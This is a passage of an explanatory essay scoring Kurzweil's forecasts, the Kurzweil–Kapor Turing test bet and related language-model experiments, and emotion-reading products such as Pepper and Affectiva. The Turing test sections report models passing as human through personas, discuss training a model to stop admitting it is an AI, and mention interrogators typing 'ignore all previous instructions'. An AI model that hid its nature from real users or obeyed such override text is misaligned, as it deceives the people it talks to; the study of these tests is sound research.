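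The figures for 2019 are shares of the 3,078 individual grades, so "12% true" means that 12% of the grades were "true", not that the assessors agreed that 12% of the predictions were true. If the grades for each prediction are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true", while 32 round to "false". Averaging pulls grades towards the middle, which makes both extremes look rarer. By either measure, the predictions for 2019 did clearly worse than those for 2009.

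### One prediction under several rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be disappearing, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-distance wireless. How well this did depends on the rule:

| Rule | Grade for 2009 |
|---|---|
| The trend must be under way | Correct |
| Overall impression, on a five-point scale | Weakly true |
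| Count it as six claims | At most 2 of 6 |
| Every claim must hold | False |
| Every claim must hold, with ten extra years | False |

Kurzweil used the first rule, pointing out that he hadn't said cables would already be gone. Armstrong rated the prediction "weakly true" because wireless parts had spread, but his own office was still full of cables. If the prediction is split into six claims, the one about disappearing cables passes, and the one about microphones might pass if phone headsets count. The other four fail because most mice, keyboards, printers and monitors still had a cable in 2009. Allowing ten more years would make the claim about printers true, but people still plugged in their monitors in 2019, so the prediction as a whole would still fail.

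Splitting a prediction can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads, on which cars drive themselves, would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. Counted as a single prediction, the forecast is wrong, but split in two it scores 50%, even though the bold claim failed and anybody could have made the safe one.

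Lenient dates explain only a small part of the disagreement. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions are those Kurzweil expected to come true within a couple of years. Without them, his score falls from 86% to 78%, still far above the volunteers' 42%. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from how generously he interprets his own predictions. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the phone, camera and headset in someone's pockets along with the printer on the desk, and noted that each might contain several processors.

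He also defended his claim that people commonly used three-dimensional chips in 2009, while citing a forecast that one major type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie's example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of the work, it predicted very little. IEEE Spectrum points out that this was already happening when he gave the talk, since people could buy a BlackBerry in 2002.

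Graders can also be too harsh. One prediction for 2019 was that computers would be largely invisible, embedded in walls, furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. Of the 30 people who graded it, 27 said false or weakly false. But by 2019 computers were in watches, earphones, car keys and even some toothbrushes, and people are unlikely to count computers they don't notice. I would be reluctant to call the statement true, but it isn't obviously worse than the one about cables.

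### Which subjects he gets wrong

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested in 2020 that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. This matters for 2029, which is mainly a forecast about software. The average grades for 2019 run from 1 (true) to 5 (false):

| Subject | Statement for 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Society | An underclass continues to be an issue | 1.3 |
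| Privacy and encryption | Strong encryption spreads, but databases record almost everything people do | 1.4 |
| Hardware | Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere | 4.4 |
| Virtual reality | An all-enveloping artificial sense of touch is widely available and fully convincing | 5.0 |
| Biology | Life expectancy is over 100 | 78.9 years in the US |

The grades support the suggestion most clearly for virtual reality. Every assessor marked the same five of the 105 statements false, and all five were about virtual touch or lifelike images of distant people. For biology, the US life expectancy in the table, which comes from *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), was more than twenty years below his forecast. The hardware results are more mixed. For example, assessors disagreed sharply about whether electronic devices had fully replaced spinning disks, perhaps because of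 the word "fully".

The case for software is weaker. The statement with the best grade is about society and required no technical foresight. The one about encryption and databases is a success, but it concerns politics as much as software. The reader's own examples were the wide use of neural networks, along with speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which had become good only in the few years before 2019. These predictions are impressive for 1999, but the reader chose them because they had come true.

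However, when Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009, he rated all but two of the first 17, which were all about computers, "correct" or "essentially correct". The two exceptions were about speech software, including a prediction that people would create most text by dictation. He was years too early even though speech recognition was his own field. He probably predicts software better than virtual reality, but the grades don't show that his software dates are reliable.

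### The moving date for defeating ageing

Kurzweil has already missed one of his own deadlines on ageing. In a 2001 essay, he expected that within ten years we would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. By 2016 he was predicting 2029, and Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil now expects it around 2032.

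The predicted date was 2011 in the 2001 forecast, 2029 in the 2016 forecast and 2032 in the 2026 forecast. It moved back 18 years between the first two forecasts, which were 15 years apart, but only three years over the following decade.

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast started from the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries. Such gains can't continue indefinitely, and they are little evidence of how long the oldest people can live.

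He now bases his optimism on AI, which can search through millions of molecules and simulate how they might act in the body. But Gefen notes that most work on ageing is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or early research in people, and often targets a single disease. Faster computers can shorten the search for a drug, but researchers still have to wait for patients to age to learn whether it lengthens their lives. That makes 2032 look very optimistic even if AI progresses as fast as he expects.

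### The case for taking him seriously

Critics can calculate these percentages because Kurzweil wrote down what he expected and when. Few other forecasters in 1999 left a comparable list, so nobody knows whether 42% for 2009 is better or worse than his peers' record. It is better than random guessing, because a specific prediction can be false in many more ways than it can be true. But some of his predictions were safe, and others depended on each other. For example, one correct guess that chips would get cheaper counts as a hit for laptops, phones and music players.

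Kurzweil's most successful prediction is probably the one about chess. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Simon and Newell had predicted the same event thirty years too early. Kurzweil's method could be expected to work for chess, because programmers already knew how to search through moves and mostly needed faster machines. His success there is weaker evidence for his other forecasts the more they depend on methods that are still unknown.

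His date for AI also looks less extreme than it did. In 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had any idea how to reverse-engineer the brain and build a machine that could pass as human by 2029. Nobody has yet reverse-engineered the brain, but their doubts about the date now look much weaker. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is as early as Kurzweil's.

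This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters aren't independent. Legg has said that he formed his expectations around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The performance of AI systems since then has made 2029 more plausible, and that evidence doesn't depend on Kurzweil's forecast.

His record is a reason to allow for delay. If his forecasts typically took twice as long as he expected, the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 would become sixty, putting human-level AI in 2059. It would be a mistake to apply that correction mechanically to a forecast with three years left, when people can test the machines themselves. Kurzweil has already prepared a defence for a near miss. In a film he made, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he argues that his vision would then still be "essentially correct". He would have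 a point against the many critics who expected it to take far longer, but his 2029 forecast would still have been wrong.

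## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor specifies details that his forecast for 2029 leaves out, including who judges the Turing test and for how long. The two men published their rules in 2002. Researchers have since run several experiments in which people couldn't tell a chatbot from a human, but the conditions differed too much from those rules to decide the bet.

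### Turing's game and his own forecast

The mathematician Alan Turing started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Most researchers now leave out the question of gender and have a human and a machine both claim to be human.

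Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that these figures belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000, which is separate from the test. They are easy to mistake for the test's pass mark.

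Turing was right about storage, since a billion bits is about 125 megabytes, and a good home computer had that much memory in 2000. But no chatbot is known to have fooled 30% of interrogators by then. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats. That arguably fulfils the forecast 14 years late, though the judges may have excused odd English and gaps in knowledge because they thought they were talking to a foreign child. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil wasn't impressed. He posted a transcript of his own chat with Goostman and said he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

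### The rules of the wager

The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029; otherwise Kapor wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes the procedure. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two. The committee appoints three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the three humans and the computer by text message for two hours each, and these 24 hours of interviews make up one trial. A session needs at least three trials.

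The computer has to meet two conditions. First, each judge says whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people. In this invented example it passes the ranking condition:

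| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The computer ties with two of the people, and ties count in its favour. If judges A and B also called it human, it would pass the trial even though judge C ranked it last.

The ranking condition matters because the computer can win the vote easily. A judge who knows there is exactly one computer, and guesses at random which one it is, will pick a person three times out of four. If each judge independently takes the computer for human with probability p, the computer wins the vote with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 84% for p = 0.75. A computer ranked at random would meet the ranking condition less often, though still more than half the time.

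The published rules also leave a gap, because they don't say how many of the three trials the computer must pass. Here is how much that matters for the vote alone:

| Chance that each judge calls the computer human | Wins one trial | Wins at least one of three | Wins all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 84% | 99.6% | 60% |

If winning one trial is enough, a weak program has a decent chance of winning the vote by luck. If the computer must win all three, even a computer that the judges can't distinguish from a person would often fail. The committee can write more detailed rules, and it would need to settle this before a session begins.

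### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor made his case in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a school admissions test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) But a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything in human life. People have bodies, know what things smell and feel like, and have emotions that shape what they can think. A computer has none of this, so Kapor argued that a smart, determined judge could expose it by asking about those experiences.

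Kapor also argued that a computer couldn't get the missing knowledge by reading. Kurzweil expected machines to learn partly from scanned books, but Kapor thought that most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words, and so it wouldn't be in the books.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, replied that machines would have bodies too, physical or virtual. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, and said this would be the main target of efforts to reverse-engineer the brain. On consciousness, he pointed out that the test measures only performance. To pass, a machine would need to talk about itself and others as a conscious person does, whether or not it had any inner experience.

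Kurzweil found the point about tacit knowledge the most compelling. He answered that machines would learn by dealing with people directly and watching them interact online. He also admitted that the computer has the added difficulty of inventing and defending a life story, which is hard even for people. He concluded that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass for one.

So far, the evidence suggests that Kapor underestimated how much people write down. In the experiments by Jones and Bergen described below, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine. They attribute this to the many descriptions of experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face in the text used to train language models. Kurzweil was right that machines could talk convincingly about such experiences, though they did so without the bodies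 he expected them to have. But Kapor's argument was about a smart, determined judge, and most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers making small talk.

### Experiments with language models

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a two-party version of the test, in which a judge talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That was fairly good, but still 13 points below the 67% for real people. Judges called ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, human 22% of the time.

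A three-party test is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported the first such test that a language model won. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

In the five-minute experiments, 126 students and 158 paid online workers took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one for each witness, and at the end had to choose which witness was human. Messages could be at most 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed wouldn't give it away. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received a persona to adopt, a 19-year-old introvert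 who knows internet culture and uses slang. The results, from 1,023 games, show how often interrogators chose the machine over the person:

| Machine | Persona | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
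| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The human win rate is the remainder, so people competing against GPT-4.5 with the persona convinced the interrogator only 27% of the time. GPT-4.5 clearly won in both groups. The LLaMa result among students is weaker. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because 45% isn't significantly below 50%, but with 108 games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%.

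Turing forecast that interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. They identified GPT-4.5 with the persona correctly 27% of the time, so it far exceeded his forecast. ELIZA also came within a few points of meeting the forecast, which suggests that fooling 30% of people for five minutes isn't very demanding.

Jones and Bergen then tripled the time to 15 minutes in a test with 205 online workers and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, but LLaMa's rate was nine points lower than among online workers in the five-minute test, and ELIZA's was about ten points lower. Either drop could be due to chance, and within the longer test, interrogators who exchanged more messages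 did no better. Still, we would expect such drops if extra time helped the judge a little.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games, the result is also consistent with judges being right in about two-thirds of games.

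Speech seems to be much harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly identified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. This doesn't help Kapor, because the wager only allows text. Turing also excluded voices, since he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones.

### Why these results don't settle the bet

The experiments differ from the wager on almost every point:

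| | Wager | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both witnesses at once |
| Judges | 3, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online workers |
| Human competitors | 3 | 1 per game |
| Judge's task | A verdict on each candidate, plus a ranking | Choose the human from a pair |
| To pass | Convince 2 of 3 judges and match the ranks of 2 of 3 people | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
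| Size | At least 3 trials | 1,023 and 396 games |
| Organiser | The wager's committee | The researchers |

The last row settles the legal question, since only a session under the wager's committee counts. The time and the judges matter most for predicting who will win. In the 15-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176, and the judge could give the candidate full attention. A persona that stays consistent for 22 messages may contradict itself over 176, and a judge with two hours can go back and check an earlier answer.

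The committee can also choose judges who know how language models fail. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments did best when they typed nonsense or used known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often weren't reliably better at spotting one. However, the experiments didn't recruit specialists, pay people for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. Until someone tests expert judges in two-hour interviews, the results are good evidence that a machine can pass as a stranger in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that one could pass the test in the bet.

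The experiments are stricter than the wager in one respect, because a win rate over hundreds of games is hard to get by luck. The wager uses only three judges, who could be unlucky or unusually gullible.

### Can a system trained to say it is an AI win?

Companies generally train their chatbots to say that they are AI systems. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot that does this in a Turing test loses immediately. Their persona instructions were enough to stop the chatbots from identifying themselves as AI in most games, and a developer could do the same with further training.

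Kurzweil can probably remove the obstacle of honesty training, unless every developer with a good enough model refuses to help. The wager's rules allow all the candidates to lie about their histories, and whoever calls a session chooses the computer. Kurzweil could therefore enter a model trained specifically for the test instead of an unmodified commercial product, perhaps starting from one like LLaMa, whose weights Meta has released for others to modify.

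The computer also has to hide what it does better than people. In an example in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is wrong by 100. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. A language model that answers every question on medieval law and organic chemistry will look suspicious, and over two hours it has many more chances to make that mistake.

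In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The description is harsh but fair, because a machine can't win by being honest. A pass would therefore show that somebody had built a machine that can convincingly pretend to be human, but not that the assistants most people use would behave that way.

### Social skill or the judges' habits

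Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they mostly didn't test intelligence in the way Turing imagined. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because its replies were sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

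Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. Its persona, an introverted teenager, may have matched what interrogators expected of a stranger online better than the human witnesses did. The human witnesses were not asked to play that persona, and they might have won more often if they had.

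Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than half the people it competes against. This is a reasonable point about ability, since natural conversation takes some skill at reading the other person. But it doesn't rule out a trick that works on most interrogators, and the persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in statistical terms.

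*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same conversations, supports the view that the judges' habits matter a lot. It gave 557 pairs of transcripts to automated judges. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55% of these pairs, and in only 40% when the machine used a persona. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text, got 89% right, and personas hardly affected it. The conversations therefore contained plenty of evidence about which witness was the machine, but people didn't notice it.

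Personas also worked on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that judges the content of the conversation. Its accuracy fell from 96% without personas to 59% with them. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time on ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time.

The bet's rules would probably bar a judge from running the transcripts through GPTZero, because they define a human as someone whose intelligence isn't enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. But a judge could learn some of the signs GPTZero detects by practising beforehand, and nothing in the published rules forbids that.

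### What forecasters expect

Barnett (2020) posted a question about this wager on the forecasting site Metaculus, titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* On 30 October 2025, the forecast stood at 85%, with 525 people taking part. The question was still open then, which suggests that no computer had yet won the bet.

Other forecasts from 2025 were less confident. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, stood at 60% on 13 July. It resolves in Kurzweil's favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so the 60% also reflects the risk that the organisers don't complete a valid session in time.

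Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of 10 May 2029 in October 2025, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as Metaculus ranges usually do, the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 was between 50% and 75%. That is hard to reconcile with the 85% forecast for the wager, unless forecasters expected the wager's committee to run an easier test. All these figures predate the May 2026 publication of the 15-minute results, which should raise the probabilities somewhat, though a two-hour interview is eight times as long.

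## Machines sold as able to read emotions, 2014 to 2022

Kapor expected a computer to reveal itself when a judge asked about feelings. From 2014, companies promised machines with a different social skill, recognizing what the person in front of them feels. SoftBank said a robot it was about to sell could do this. The American company Affectiva and the market research firm Gartner predicted that phones, cars and household devices would do it by dates that have now passed.

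### Pepper

Pepper is a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, with wheels instead of legs and a touchscreen on its chest. SoftBank developed it with Aldebaran, a French robot maker it controlled, and unveiled it near Tokyo on 5 June 2014. SoftBank (2014) claimed in the headline of its announcement that Pepper "reads emotions", but in the list of planned features it wrote only that Pepper "estimates emotions based on expressions and voice tones". The second claim is weaker, because a machine can estimate emotions and usually be wrong.

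SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told the press conference that people might remember it centuries later as the day computers changed, according to The Japan Times (2014). He also admitted that Pepper was less capable than robots in films and called it "a first step", IEEE Spectrum reported. On stage, the robot asked Son whether he was smiling from the bottom of his heart, and when he chuckled, Pepper approved, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Aldebaran Robotics Built Its Friendly Humanoid Robot, Pepper*. An audience can't tell from such an exchange whether the robot has detected a smile or followed a script.

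SoftBank planned to start selling Pepper in February 2015 for 198,000 yen, a little under $2,000 at the time. Sales to the public began in June, and the first 1,000 robots sold out in one minute. By July, SoftBank (2015) was advertising Pepper as the first personal robot "that has its own emotions". Thirteen months earlier, it had claimed only that Pepper could recognise emotions. Programmers can give a robot an internal state called "joy" that makes it wave its arms, but this is no evidence that it feels anything.

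The early demand for Pepper didn't last. SoftBank stopped making the robot in August 2020 because unsold units were piling up, though a spokeswoman told Fortune (2021) that production might resume. *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* (Nussey, Reuters) cites one unnamed source who said 27,000 were made. The number sold may be lower.

Pepper's emotion software was part of the trouble. According to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Halts Production of $1,800 Pepper Humanoid Robot* (2021), engineers found that the robot switched between states too quickly and unnaturally. But customers kept asking whether it could vacuum, and in 2018 SoftBank released a floor-cleaning robot. People may have wanted help with chores more than a machine that noticed their moods, so we can't tell from the weak sales how well Pepper read emotions.

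SoftBank sold Aldebaran, Pepper's original maker, in 2022. A buyer in Shenzhen acquired the company in 2025, according to Popa (2026) in *Boston Dynamics spinoff looks to build robots for entertainment*. In February 2026 SoftBank's robotics company announced a new version, Pepper+, and a Guinness record for the first mass-produced humanoid service robot, according to the news agency Report, citing Kyodo. Pepper+ is meant to demonstrate and recommend products as well as talk, which is a reasonable job for a robot but far from the affectionate home companion that Son described in 2014.

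### Emotion chips and phones that know you better than your family

Affectiva grew out of the MIT Media Lab and sells software that measures viewers' reactions to advertisements. Its co-founder Rana el Kaliouby had the idea as a lonely doctoral student in Cambridge, when she noticed that her laptop could not detect how she felt. In *This app knows how you feel*, a talk filmed in May 2015 (el Kaliouby, 2015), she said she thought that in five years "all our devices are going to have an emotion chip", according to the transcript from NPR (2015).

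Affectiva compared this chip to the GPS chip in a phone. It would have an optical sensor, and perhaps others, and with the owner's consent would passively collect data about their face, voice and body. Software on the device or in the cloud would then infer the owner's emotions.

El Kaliouby repeated the forecast with later dates. Computer History Museum's *How Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence* quotes her as saying "three to five years", probably from an interview the museum recorded in June 2017 and released as *Engineering Emotional Intelligence* (2018). That October, she wrote in MIT Technology Review's *We Need Computers with Empathy* (2017) that she expected the technologies around us to become "emotion-aware in the next five years". Three months later, Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 people's personal devices would "know more" about their emotional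 state than their families did.

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| All devices have an emotion chip | May 2015 | 2020 |
| All devices have an emotion chip | Probably June 2017 | 2020 to 2022 |
| The technologies around us are emotion-aware | October 2017 | October 2022 |
| Personal devices know more about a person's emotional state than the family does | January 2018 | 2022 |

The forecasts about the chip failed. Phones had good enough cameras and processors by 2020, so a generous reading could drop the requirement for a chip and count any device that read emotions. But she had said all devices would, and most still didn't. The forecast in the October 2017 article was even harder to meet, because it was for devices that read and respond to people's states "just the way humans do".

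Some of her examples proved more accurate than the forecast. In the 2015 talk she imagined a car that could sense a tired driver, and since July 2022 the European Union has required drowsiness warnings in newly approved car models. The Swedish company Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021. However, tiredness isn't an emotion, and a car can often detect it from the steering without monitoring the driver's face.

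Gartner's forecast is harder to score because the meaning of "know more" is unclear. A fair test might ask people several times a day how they feel and count how often their phone's guess is closer than a close relative's. Gartner proposed no such test and gave no probability. It based the forecast on the spread of virtual assistants and on commercial products that could already analyse faces, voices and behaviour, but it offered no measurements of those products' accuracy.

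On any ordinary reading, Gartner's forecast was wrong, since most phones in 2022 weren't designed to identify their owner's emotions. Amazon came closer with Halo, a wristband launched in 2020 that assessed the wearer's tone of voice, but it dropped the product in 2023. Phones do hold searches, messages and sleep records that a family never sees, and the forecast could be defended on that basis, but storing those records is different from interpreting them to work out the owner's mood.

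Gartner made other loose predictions in the same press release. It expected passwords to account for less than 10% of digital authentications through 2022, but they were still a normal way to log in that year. It also predicted that by 2021 a tenth of people with wearable devices would have changed their lifestyles and so extended their lives by six months on average. Nobody could have checked the claim about lifespan in 2021, because most of those people were still alive.

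### From a face to a label

Programs of the kind el Kaliouby demonstrated first find a face in the picture and draw a box around it. They then locate points on the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and measure how those points move from one frame to the next.

Psychologists describe these movements with a system that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, which gives each small facial movement, or action unit, a number. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and action unit 4 draws the eyebrows together. El Kaliouby counted about 45 action units. Measuring them is a fairly hard engineering problem, because bad light or a turned head can hide a movement. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) mentions a competition in which 38 groups announced that they would enter their face-reading programs, but only four submitted results.

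In the last step, the program matches the movements to an emotion. Developers give it many labeled pictures, and it learns which patterns go with "angry" or "happy". Some newer programs skip the measurements and learn directly from the image. Affectiva started with tens of thousands of photographs of people smiling or frowning, and by 2017 it had six million videos of faces from 87 countries.

The quality of the labels matters more than their number. A label records either the emotion an actor was told to show or an annotator's guess from looking at the picture, and neither requires anyone to know what the person felt. So when a program gives a face a score of 80% for anger, the face closely resembles pictures labeled angry, but the chance that the person is angry may be much lower than 80%.

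### How often people scowl when angry

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science tested what they call the common view, that a particular set of facial movements reliably reveals a particular emotion. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. In it, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Angry people may instead cry, smile or widen their eyes, and people also scowl when they aren't angry.

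The most useful figures in the review come from a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with rates for individual emotions ranging from 15% to 25%. These rates are mostly better than chance, so faces carry some information. But a program that relies on the expected face would miss at least three-quarters of the episodes.

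Field studies gave similar results. Researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match and looked for the smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many psychologists consider the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

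People's faces match the expected expressions much better when they are asked to pose, probably because they act out what they believe an angry or frightened person looks like. This is a serious problem for software trained on posed pictures, because it may learn stereotypes that people rarely show otherwise. Even acting doesn't always produce the stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

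Barrett and colleagues also ask whether a face is specific to one emotion, and most studies don't report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 25% of those moments, but also scowls in 5% of all other moments, perhaps from concentration. The chance that a scowl means anger is then:

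(0.25 × 0.05) ÷ (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

Now suppose that somebody has just insulted this person, and that half of all people would be angry in that position. With the same scowling rates, the chance that the scowling person is angry rises to 83%. A relative who heard the insult can take it into account, but a program that sees only the face can't.

Barrett and colleagues therefore say that companies' software detects facial movements, not emotions. They don't claim that faces are meaningless, and they think programs that also used posture, voice, situation and a person's history might do much better. Better algorithms for reading the face alone wouldn't solve the problem.

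### What defenders of facial expressions reply

Specialists disagreed about this. Ekman surveyed emotion researchers in 2014, and 80% of the 149 who replied saw compelling evidence that some emotions have universal signals in the face or voice. Barrett and colleagues point out that he didn't ask how much expressions vary. A researcher could believe both that people everywhere understand a scowl as anger and that angry people usually don't scowl.

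Much of the evidence for universal expressions concerns whether people agree about what a face means. An article on Paul Ekman's website, answering an earlier piece by Barrett, points out that people from very different cultures match faces to a list of emotion words in the same way, and that researchers have replicated this result nearly 200 times. It adds that people in rural India and the United States also gave similar answers when they could use their own words.

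Barrett and colleagues reply that agreement is highest when people choose from a short list, which may hint at the answer. They cite a study in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea labelled photographs Ekman had taken of another people in the same country. The islanders matched his labels no better than chance, whether they chose from nine words or used their own. They also tend to interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat.

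Other defenders accept that six emotions with one face each is too crude. In *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says for the Twenty-First Century*, Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019) accuse other critics of attacking an outdated version of the theory and focusing too narrowly on those six faces. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as Barrett's review, proposes mapping many more emotions and expressions. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression have especially similar meanings across cultures, which is again evidence about what observers see in a face.

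Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, address the harder question of what people feel. They showed 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes to nearly 1,400 people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants filmed their faces with a webcam and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt, which gave 45,231 recorded reactions. A model then predicted the reported feelings from the facial movements.

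The method worked well for groups. When the researchers averaged everyone's reactions to a video, the predicted and reported feelings had a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate, because people react so differently to the same video.

The model probably did better because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction because some people in the pilot had held back, but people often hold back in daily life too. Cowen also has a commercial interest in the result, because he founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring emotional expression.

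I think the study supports part of Affectiva's business but undermines its forecasts. Advertisers can find out whether an audience found a joke funny by averaging many faces. A phone that reacts to its owner's frown has only one face to read, and the predictions from single faces were weak.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the European ban

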